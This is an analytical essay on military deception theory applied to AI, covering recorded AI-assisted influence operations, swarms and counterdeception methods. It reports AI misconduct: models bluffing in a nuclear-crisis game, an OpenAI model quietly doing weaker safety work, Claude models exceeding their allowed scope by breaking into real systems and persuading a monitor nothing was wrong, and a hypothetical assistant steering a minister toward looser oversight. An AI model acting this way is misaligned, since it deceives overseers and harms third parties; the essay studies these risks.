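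Barton Whaley's list of battles probably left out many failed deceptions, whereas AI companies are likely to miss deceptions that succeed quietly. The companies can't see operations that run on models the operators host themselves, and OpenAI says China's strategy emphasises such models. The companies also stopped several campaigns before an audience could form.

### Modelling the filter and feeding preconceptions

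To model one commander's filter, a staff needs people who know his language and have weeks or months to read about him, so it can do this for only a few important targets. A language model can do much of the reading needed to model anyone who writes online.

One operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group in exile, targeted private individuals. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. The operators used about 52,000 messages to build psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran.

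Another operator, perhaps a contractor for Chinese state security, wanted to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude searched material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people with money troubles, separated families or fading convictions. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the recruitment messages in the local dialect and then checked them in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert.

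The claim that such dossiers can predict a decision is still conjecture. A list of someone's opinions and weaknesses may reveal little about which evidence they will accept. Testing a dossier would require writing down its predictions beforehand and comparing them with what the person does. Tailoring added little in the largest persuasion experiments, though those used far less information about each person.

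Feeding an audience's preconceptions used to require writers who knew that audience's grievances and slang. Ohlberg notes that China had too few skilled people who knew the right foreign languages, and AI eases that shortage. The French agency rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Chinese operators exploited Americans' worries about electricity bills by posting comments and images that blamed data centres, alongside links to genuine news.

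AI agents can write text with little effort, so an operator can use them to apply Magruder's principle (it is easier to reinforce an existing belief than to change it) to every audience at once. It is less clear whether this changes decisions, though the petition experiments suggest that it may help get people to act.

### Many channels with one author

The Allies needed a large staff to keep their spies, radio traffic and bombing consistent. AI agents can keep a story consistent by loading the same instructions. Several of the operators Anthropic banned stored their doctrine, approved sources and forbidden words in shared files, so the people producing the content did not need to coordinate with or even know each other.

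When several outlets repeat the same claim, readers can easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles that a network of outlets then repeated, so that the outlets seemed to confirm one another. A Russian campaign that OpenAI found promoted an "International Burke Institute", which claimed to have famous experts and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

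Under R. V. Jones's lemma, 70 sites with one owner count as a single channel. Such sites may also reach people who never visit them, because chatbots can repeat their claims. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that chatbots did this on subjects with little mainstream coverage.

The recorded operations are good evidence that one person can now run many seemingly separate sources, but not that this would deceive a government, which has embassies, satellites and intercepted messages that the operator does not control.

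### Swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect "swarms" of AI agents to combine these methods (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). The agents would have lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. They would work across platforms, adapt to people's reactions in real time, and need very little human supervision.

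The main worry is false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. AI agents posing as a few thousand people in groups that normally disagree could make a fringe view look like common ground. The agents could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever did best. Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money.

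*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes AI swarms from simple networks of automated accounts and from invented personas that people still direct, and says that fully autonomous swarms have not yet been proven to be in wide use. Most of the campaigns in the table seem to use human-directed personas.

Running a whole campaign has also proved difficult for models. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises an Anthropic test on simulated social media, which used versions of the company's models with less safety training. Claude Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria for success when told to discourage a candidate's voters, and 42.1% when told to inflame social divisions. Anthropic judged that the model still needed substantial human direction. The ordinary version refused both tasks, but an operator who runs his own model may not face a refusal. Anthropic has released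 stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what is possible at the end of 2026.

Getting the attention of undecided people is a harder problem for a swarm. The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016, which Schroeder and colleagues cite as an example of the limits of human operators, mostly reached people who already agreed with it. More posts alone would not have reached anyone else. A swarm would have to gain acceptance in communities with undecided members. Schroeder and colleagues forecast that agents could do this by mapping social networks and joining the vulnerable groups.

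Widespread use might also make the method less effective. If people learn that much of what they read online is artificial, an invented majority will influence them less. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome that distrust. But it would be of little use to an operator who wanted a particular decision.

### Feedback that measures the wrong thing

An AI agent can study how one post performed and rewrite the next almost immediately, while human operators need time to do this. OpenAI found a report in which Chinese operators planned repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences.

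In Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian espionage operation had the most complete feedback loop. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt and retested it until it went undetected. The loop worked because the agents could directly observe whether they had achieved their goal of avoiding detection.

The results of persuasion are rarely so clear. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views, but the platform's own fake accounts were generating them. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. An agent that used those figures to choose its messages would be tailoring them to its own fake accounts.

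Tests on real people are informative, but they need a lot of people when the action is rare. Suppose one version of a message gets 10 people in 10,000 to act and another gets 11. A tester would need about 1.6 million people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. This may be feasible for a large campaign aimed at the public, but nobody can run such a test on a single person, such as a head of government. An agent could test messages on a language model told to imitate the leader, but the results would be useful only to the extent that the imitation was accurate.

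### Overload, haste and false alarms

A staff can write only so much plausible material in a day, which used to limit what Komov called overload. Language models largely remove that limit. Most recorded floods have targeted the public or dissidents. Chinese networks have tried to drown out news of protests, for example, and the users that OpenAI banned asked for short comments in bulk. A flood might also delay an intelligence service at a critical moment, but this is conjecture. The service could use AI to sort the material, although an adversary could then try to fool the sorting system.

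Time pressure is harder to automate. AI agents can send many messages at once, at any hour. The operators who impersonated the Iranian activist, for example, sent a false breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts simultaneously. But sending a message quickly doesn't give the reader a reason to hurry. People hurry when they expect to lose something by waiting, and an operator who controls only words can seldom arrange that. Operators would do better to use a deadline that already exists, and several of the campaigns Anthropic found were timed to elections.

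Conditioning used to be expensive. Egypt had to mobilise reservists again and again, whereas a false account can behave harmlessly for months at almost no cost. The Malaysian platform "warmed up" its accounts to make them look real before it used them, and the Instagram accounts linked to the People's Mojahedin began with posts that did not mention the group. Such posts can make moderators and followers less suspicious. Conditioning a general staff would be much harder, because it watches troops and aircraft, which an agent cannot move by running false accounts.

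### Nuclear crises between language models

Researchers can use games to study bluffing and deadlines without waiting for a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

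On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action, and privately chose one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that side that this was an accident.

The models' actions differed from their announcements about 30% of the time, and Gemini's differed half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but in the nuclear stages most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

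Robert Axelrod's rule predicts a similar pattern of honesty when stakes are small and deception when they are large. Payne concludes that Claude built trust deliberately. The explanation he quotes from the model does not fully support this conclusion, because it describes Claude escalating when its military position had become catastrophic. A player with no plan to deceive could leave the same record if it announced moderate moves and abandoned them when it began to lose.

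GPT-5.2's games look more like conditioning. It sometimes threatened much more severe actions than it took, and its opponents came to predict restraint. In one game, it announced a severe action on turn 18 but took a mild one. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident in the program turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

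GPT-5.2 played 12 games against the other models. It lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six wins would fall among the deadline games. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The games are good evidence that language models can make misleading announcements and reason about what an opponent believes. They are weaker evidence about how readily models would do so elsewhere, because the models had to give an announcement and an action separately, which encouraged bluffing. The models are also a poor stand-in for human leaders. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, whereas Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

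### Use it now, or wait?

Axelrod's rule implies opposite policies for two assets that AI makes possible. It favors using a disposable account for deception early, because the account costs little to replace and a platform may delete it even if it stays quiet. It favors waiting for high stakes before deceiving through an assistant that many decision-makers trust, because the assistant can stay useful for a long time but one exposed lie could ruin it.

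Suppose again that nine events in ten have stakes of 1 and the tenth has stakes of 100, and that using the asset gains an amount equal to the stakes. The other numbers below are also invented. The account has a high discount per event because it may soon be gone anyway.

| Asset | Discount per event | Chance of surviving use | Value if used every time | Value if saved for the large stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
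| Disposable account | 0.80 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| Trusted assistant | 0.02 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 84.1 |

The owner of the account should use it at once, especially if it is cheap to replace. Some operators warm accounts up first, but mainly to avoid detection. The assistant, by contrast, is worth about seven times as much if its owner waits.

The case for waiting may be even stronger than the table suggests. In Axelrod's model, the owner loses something whenever he holds back, but an assistant that gives honest advice on small matters may lose nothing and gain trust. A lie to one user could also destroy the trust of others. If a government secretly controlled an assistant that 300 foreign officials used, lying to one of them could end the government's influence over the other 299.

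This is conjecture, because none of the recorded campaigns used a trusted assistant in this way. AI companies also replace their models often, and an assistant gains nothing by waiting for an important decision if it will be replaced before then.

### AI agents with goals of their own

In all the recorded campaigns, people chose the goal, but an AI agent could also influence people to serve a goal of its own. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research, defines deception by its effects, leaving aside whether a machine can intend anything. Under this definition, a system deceives when it sends a signal, the receiver forms a belief that differs from the system's own, and the receiver acts reasonably on that belief in a way that benefits the system or could benefit it later. The deception is sustained if it keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth over many steps, to the system's advantage.

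People who worry about extreme influence from such agents argue that an agent could gain it by earning trust for being right and taking over more of the reading and summarising that decisions depend on, even if nothing it said was irresistible. Officials who ignored its advice would do worse than colleagues who followed it, so they would have good reason to defer.

Suppose an assistant has advised a minister well for two years, and the minister is now deciding whether AI agents may act without human approval. The assistant would gain from a looser rule, and it could push the minister toward one without saying anything false. It could describe in detail the problems that delays cause and reduce a report on accidents to one line. If the minister asked for the opposing case, it could give a weak one. The minister's staff might use the same assistant and reach the same view, and the minister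 might then count them as independent sources.

Sceptics reply that politicians already depend on experts they can't fully check. Many experts exaggerate the importance of their own field, and politicians trust some too much and others too little, but democracies have survived this. On this view, an AI adviser would have considerable influence without being extremely persuasive. Rival AI systems might expose its omissions, and its developers would have reason to limit what it says about topics such as its own trustworthiness.

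The sceptical case holds only if decision-makers still understand what they are deciding. If events moved too fast or became too complicated for a minister to follow, even with help from the assistant's critics, the minister would have to defer to somebody. Some sceptics accept this, but would describe the danger as over-reliance on a competent adviser rather than persuasion.

The comparison with human experts also overlooks that a thousand copies of one assistant may all lean the same way, while a thousand human advisers have different biases that partly cancel out. Rival systems would help only if their errors differed and officials saw answers from more than one.

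Existing experiments support parts of both arguments. A chatbot's unrequested opinions had little effect, but people trusted a consistently wrong adviser when they never learned the right answers. The argument from earned trust therefore looks strongest for decisions whose results arrive late or never.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can mislead the people it works for without being told to. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Developers may therefore not always get an accurate picture of a model's work, but the result does not show that the model was trying to steer their decisions.

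### What scale does not supply

In January 1991 the American-led coalition wanted Iraq to keep its best troops, the Republican Guard, facing the coast of Kuwait. According to Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025), the coalition set out inflatable decoys, broadcast false radio traffic and rehearsed landings from the sea. The Iraqis also noticed fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new camps that pointed to the real attack farther west, but dismissed them as routine.

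AI agents could have written the radio traffic and the stories for the press, but they could not have put the US Marines off the coast. The Iraqis would have had less reason to explain away the convoys if there had been no real ships and troops offshore. False images can sometimes replace physical evidence, but much less reliably when the target can check them with its own aircraft or satellites.

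Scale can also make secrecy harder. Ukraine kept its 2024 attack on Kursk secret partly by letting only a handful of senior officers plan it. A campaign with thousands of messages leaves thousands of clues. Suppose each false account has a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation, independently of the others. The chance that no account exposes it is about 76% with 27 accounts, but falls to about one in 23,000 with 1,000 accounts.

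The recorded campaigns left many such clues. The French agency's sites shared a hosting set-up, and some of them published nearly identical articles within three minutes. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompt instructions and repeated wording in another campaign's texts to trace how they were generated. Iranian operators hid their location from Anthropic's systems but named their employers in conversations with Claude. An operator who runs his own model doesn't expose his conversations to an AI company, but his published texts can still give him away.

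The deception of Iraq also had a single target, because Saddam Hussein had absolute control of his forces. A campaign that writes to a million people may be worthwhile in an election, but it gives no obvious advantage over a single leader, who may never see the posts. The impersonation of the Iranian activist and the attempt to recruit informants in Syria used far fewer messages than the big networks of false accounts, but they were more like military deception. In each conversation, the operator was trying to influence one person and could learn something from the reply.

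## What happens when the decision-maker relies on AI or is an AI?

Colonel S. Leonenko, who described the filter in reflexive control, also asked in 1995 what would change if the opponent used computers. According to Thomas, Leonenko thought a computer might expose a deception that a staff would miss, because it handles data quickly and accurately. But because it lacks human intuition, it might sometimes be easier to steer than a person. He was especially concerned about reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance, which he called "impassive" in assessing events.

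A program that compares thousands of radio intercepts can quickly find that one headquarters seems to be in two towns at once. A sergeant looking at a photograph might notice that a camp for 5,000 soldiers has no rubbish heaps. The computers Leonenko knew would have checked for rubbish heaps only if a programmer had thought to include them. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text, some of it about camps and soldiers, and might mention the missing heaps unprompted. Such a model shares the earlier computers' advantage of speed, but it is less clear that it shares their lack of intuition.

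### Dummy tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to drive its forces out of Kosovo. The Yugoslavs set out dummy tanks made of wood or canvas and real ones that had rusted. *Liberation Of Kosovo* (Fisk, 1999) also reported fake guns and painted roads. *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority* (Thomas, 2000) says the Yugoslavs may also have let reconnaissance aircraft see real equipment by day, then replaced it with dummies at night. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) saw the number of decoys grow as the war went on.

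People argued for more than a year about how much NATO had hit. In an exchange of letters in 2000, John Barry of Newsweek and Stephen Aubin defended very different figures. Barry relied on a draft report by investigators who had searched Kosovo for damaged equipment, while Aubin relied on NATO's revised count.

| Estimate | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, soon after the war | 120 | 220 | 450 |
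| NATO's revised count | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, from the draft report | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared holdings, January 1999 to January 2000 | 9 | 20 | 15 |

The middle two rows may not contradict each other. Aubin's figures are for vehicles that NATO struck, while the investigators were looking for what remained on the ground, and a damaged tank can drive away or be taken for repair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* also objects that Newsweek treated a working draft as a suppressed report. Yugoslavia had reasons to understate its losses and may have replaced some of the lost vehicles. Still, the low figures make it doubtful that NATO destroyed close to 120 tanks.

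Decoys explain only part of the gap. Thomas cites a magazine report that 500 of 3,000 precision-guided weapons hit decoys. NATO aircraft also stayed above 15,000 feet, the weather was often bad, and the Yugoslavs could hide and scatter their tanks because no NATO army was advancing on them. NATO did waste weapons on the decoys while its stocks were running low.

The case is good evidence that cheap dummies can fool an air force with excellent sensors, but poor evidence about how easily they fool computers. Thomas writes that both human and software interpreters made mistakes, but NATO's rules required pilots to recognise a target by eye before firing, so a person usually had to be fooled too. Trust in the sensors may also have slowed NATO in correcting its mistakes. In July 1999 NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, told American senators that his forces had recognised the decoys, and he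 dismissed contrary reports as disinformation. He later lowered his count of destroyed tanks from 110 to 93.

### How a false report becomes an order

When an army uses AI to prepare decisions, a false report passes through more stages before it reaches the person who decides. Suppose an enemy plants a forged order for an attack in the north, and an intelligence agency receives it along with 200 genuine documents. A language model condenses them all to one page, which includes the line "documents indicate an attack in the north". Another model reads the page and recommends moving the reserve north, and an officer has five minutes to approve the move.

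An expert holding the forged order might notice the wrong stamp or wonder how the agency got it. The officer reading the summary can't do either, because it leaves out both the stamp and the source. It may also leave out doubts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models and found that the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion were nearly five times as high as in summaries written by people. Newer models may do better, and the finding may not apply to intelligence reports, but omitting the word "possibly" from a warning of war matters at least as much as omitting it from a scientific summary.

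The loss can make human approval nearly worthless as a check. Suppose an officer must approve every decision, and the first model catches half of all forgeries. If the officer reads the originals and catches 60% of the forgeries the model missed, 20 of every 100 forgeries get through. If the officer reads only the summary and catches 10% of the forgeries the model missed, 45 get through.

This comparison slightly understates the model's usefulness, since nobody can read 200 documents in five minutes. An officer without a model might read ten of them and miss the forgery, or read the forgery and miss the genuine documents that contradict it. The model could improve on that, as long as the officer does not mistake its summary for the evidence.

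### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's advice. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook something because the machine did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this by having volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a computer aid that was usually right noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while those without the aid noticed 97% of the same events.

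Holbrook and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to war. Volunteers briefly saw images, identified targets as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could reconsider. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases, even though it disagreed at random. This substantially reduced their accuracy.

People vary in how much they defer to AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore help officers, but a short course could make them more likely to over-rely on AI.

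Most of these participants were not soldiers, and their mistakes put no lives at risk, but a similar mistake has killed people in war. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile without any enemy deception. A US Defense Science Board task force later observed that Patriot's operators were trained to trust its software.

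An officer who is right 70% of the time should usually defer to a machine that is right 90% of the time. But a deceiver chooses when to make the machine wrong, so its accuracy under ordinary conditions is a poor guide to its accuracy when an opponent has prepared the evidence.

### Text planted for chatbots

Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to put false evidence in front of an AI system. Developers train language models partly on text from the web, and many chatbots also search the web when they answer. A planted page can affect a model during training or appear in a chatbot's search results years later.

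Training is the harder of these to study. Souly and colleagues (2025) showed that about 250 planted documents could make language models of several sizes produce gibberish after a particular phrase, even though the largest learned from far more text than the smallest. But making a model give a foreign ministry one specific, plausible falsehood could be much harder.

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, which led some researchers to suspect that they were aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 the news-rating company NewsGuard reported that it had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim they were asked about.

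Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less in a study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of those references came with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that chatbots referred to the network mainly when better sources were missing (a "data void").

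The two rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already spreading, and worded some of its questions like those of a person trying to produce propaganda. These choices are reasonable for testing whether chatbots can repeat the claims, but they do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter them. The data-void explanation seems better for now, and the Global Disinformation Index's 2026 finding about subjects with little mainstream coverage fits it.

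If data voids are the cause, a million more articles about a famous battle will have little effect, because chatbots already have plenty of better sources. But an influencer may be able to choose a subject that hardly anyone else has written about. A question about the loading limit of a minor bridge, or the loyalties of a provincial official, might have only one answer on the web. An adviser preparing a brief for a minister could easily ask something that narrow.

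### When the model explained the evidence away

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth case. In each test, a model had to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

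In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that inspect new packages. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as simulated. When it found many real web addresses, it called them a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

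To find out whether the model could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the test, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence, but it seldom did so during a task it had begun by treating as an exercise.

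This resembles how Israeli intelligence in 1973 mistook Egypt's preparations for war for one more exercise. The analogy is imperfect because nobody was trying to deceive Mythos 5, whose instructions were false by mistake. It is also uncertain whether a model holds beliefs as an analyst does, and a mistaken belief would not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. The researchers replayed the moment when it committed to the package, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

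Anthropic therefore describes two failings, biased reasoning and recklessness. In July it said the model seemed to believe it was in a simulation, and it now regrets relying so heavily on the model's own account. The newer assessment also comes from the company that built the model, though the research organisation METR is to investigate independently.

The model also seems to have become less likely to stop the longer it kept going. When the researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction given at the start of a task that lasts many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

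The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, though in most replays it continued. Leonenko expected computers to be vulnerable because they lacked intuition, but these models had something closer to a preconception, which they defended at length in their reasoning.

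Their reasoning could also mislead another machine. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at risk. An overseer who relies on such a monitor could be told that nothing is wrong during an attack.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), drawing on the company's report, describes how the theft began with ordinary deception of people. In June an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who worked with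 him.

In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job, and posed as recruiters for a fake company. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they built his trust with a social media account full of personal photographs and videos. They then sent him a test assignment containing hidden malware. He saw what looked like a normal application, believed it was one, and ran the file, so the deception worked at every step from seeing to doing.

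*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the AI tool was new. He says "None of it required a model" about the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the stolen credentials, which were all familiar methods.

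Segal is probably right about the other steps, but the published accounts don't make clear how the attackers used the tool. They may have deceived it with misleading instructions, or they may equally have used access it already had. The theft is strong evidence that a company's own AI can help an intruder, but much weaker evidence that the attackers deceived it.

In the last step of the theft, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious program against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. The service received valid credentials and approved the transfers. A bank clerk asked to hand over hundreds of millions of dollars in a few minutes would probably have phoned someone first, even if the paperwork was in order. Leonenko's word "impassive" describes the service well.

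### One model, many users

Deceivers learn little about other generals by studying one, but if they find a weakness in a widely used AI model, they may be able to use it against everyone who relies on that model.

Suppose ten allied governments each use a different system to assess documents, and each system independently has a 5% chance of accepting a particular forgery. The chance that six or more accept it is about three in a million. If all ten governments instead use the same model, and it gives them all the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all ten accept the forgery. The average number of governments fooled is 0.5 in both cases, but with the shared model, any government that is fooled can point to nine others that agree.

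The deceiver can also test a deception before using it. The British could not try Garbo's messages on Hitler before sending them, but anyone can buy access to a commercial model and see how it responds. If each version of a forgery has an independent 5% chance of fooling the model, someone who tests 50 versions has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. The target never sees the failed versions, which might have made him suspicious.

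These figures apply only if the target's system behaves like the copy the deceiver tested. A government may add its own instructions and secret data, use a model that outsiders can't buy, or change models without announcing it. A model can also give different answers to the same question. All of this would make rehearsal less reliable, though probably not useless.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent advice. Zou and colleagues (2023) found that text designed to make openly available models ignore their safety training sometimes also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared many language models and found that, in one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would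 agree only a third of the time. A minister who consults three chatbots may therefore have fewer than three independent channels in the sense of Jones's lemma.

### Less time to notice

Armies adopt AI partly to decide faster, and a faster decision leaves less time for contradictory evidence to arrive. In the earlier example of an attack on a Friday morning, the false signs had to stay convincing for 42 hours before the enemy decided, including six while his scouts reported. If AI cut his analysis and decision to an hour each, the signs would have to stay convincing for only eight hours.

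Suppose reports that would expose the deception arrive at random, one a day on average. The chance that none arrives before the decision is about 17% if the decision takes 42 hours and 72% if it takes eight. The deceiver therefore benefits when his opponent decides faster, even if the deception itself is no better.

People may also check information less when they are rushed. According to American intelligence doctrine, quoted in Thomas's article on Kosovo, time pressure can make it hard to distinguish processing information from producing finished intelligence, and so limit how well anyone evaluates it. Much the same could happen when a model produces a finished assessment within seconds of receiving the data.

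At Binance, the attackers emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes. Staff noticed the large transfers, but while they investigated, the attackers took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin. The company lost more time working out how to revoke the attackers' access.

Speed could instead help the target. A commander whose analysts finish in an hour could spend the rest of the day looking for evidence against their conclusion and still decide sooner than before. He could also reverse a mistake more quickly, although his reserve would still need 12 hours to move. But if he thinks his opponent is also using AI to decide in an hour, he may feel that waiting is too risky.

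## What defences are recorded, and would they hold against AI?

Counterdeception means detecting deception and limiting its effect. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) found many historical accounts of military deception but few of counterdeception, and even fewer theories of how to do it. Governments have also tried to protect whole populations, and AI companies and legislators have begun to limit what AI systems may do. Few of these defences have been properly tested, and hardly any have been tested against AI.

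### Counting origins instead of reports

Jones's lemma implies that a target should want independent channels, and the simplest way to apply it is to trace every report back to its origin. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being wrong, and three report the same thing. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three repeat one informant, the chance is 10%.

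Usually the analyst doesn't know which is true. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that the three share an origin, the chance that all are false is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%

Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the reports share an origin. A fourth report with the same doubt about its origin would lower the risk only to about 2.01%, so she would do better to spend the afternoon tracing the three she has.

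The historical evidence for checking reports against independent sources is good, though nobody has run a trial of it. In 1944 the British could read decoded German messages to check whether their double agents were succeeding, while in 2022 Moscow apparently had no such check on its agents in Ukraine. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several Western services had reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger, but much of that reporting came from one set of forged documents. This defence is hard to set up, because a second satellite or network of informants takes years to build. Agencies also hide the names of their sources, which makes it harder to notice that two reports come from the same person.

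AI agents make it very easy to create sources that look independent, since one operator can run 70 news sites. The defender can also destroy real independence by accident, for example by having one language model summarise all the incoming reports. A government therefore needs at least one channel that outsiders can't write to and that reaches the decision-maker without passing through the same model as the rest. This could be its own aircraft or an officer who goes to look.

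### Looking for what doesn't fit

In their work on detecting deception, Barton Whaley and Jeffrey Busby argued that a fake can never match the real thing in every respect, so a deception always leaves incongruities for someone to find. Stech and Elsässer think analysts often notice such anomalies but blame them on a broken sensor or a gap in intelligence collection.

Stech and Elsässer call it local deception when a broken camera, or an agent who invents a story for money, affects one channel. An enemy with a plan has to make the radio traffic, the agents and the photographs support the same story for weeks, so the oddities he causes should form a pattern. R. V. Jones suggested examining how much the evidence varies as well as its average. For example, a real headquarters might average 40 messages a day but send 15 on one day and 80 on another, while a few radio operators imitating it from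 a script may send about 40 every day.

Jones also advised provoking the enemy into revealing more. American codebreakers did this before the Battle of Midway in 1942. They suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the island send an unencrypted report that its water plant had failed. The Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed the suspicion.

Most of the evidence that searching for incongruities works comes from stories in which somebody found one. Real events are full of oddities too. Heuer (1981) warns in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that people are reluctant to accept accident and error as explanations, and that they find deception a satisfying explanation because it is so orderly. A careful search also takes skilled staff a lot of time.

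AI can compare thousands of documents and find a date or unit number that doesn't match. But a forger can run the same check and correct any flaws it finds before sending anything, so this defence will probably lose much of its value for text. Physical incongruities should remain useful clues for longer, because an AI agent can't easily add the missing wheel tracks behind a dummy tank.

### Weighing competing hypotheses

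Heuer, a former CIA officer, thought that analysts usually test evidence against the one explanation they already favour. In his remedy, which became known as the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and prefers the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. The commander defending a bridge and a ford might draw up such a table.

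| Evidence | Attack at the bridge | Attack at the ford, feint at the bridge | Exercise, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy radio traffic opposite the bridge | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A prisoner says the attack will come at the bridge | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| No ammunition stocks near the bridge | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Swimmers measure the depth of the ford at night | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
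| Number of inconsistencies | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The radio traffic fits every explanation, so it doesn't help the commander choose between them, even though it looked like the best evidence for an attack at the bridge. Overall, the evidence in the table favours an attack at the ford.

It would still do so if nobody had seen any swimmers, by zero contradictions to one. This is a weakness of the method. Heuer observed that almost any evidence can be made to fit a theory of deception, so choosing the explanation with the fewest contradictions will tend to favour deception whenever the analyst lists it as a possibility.

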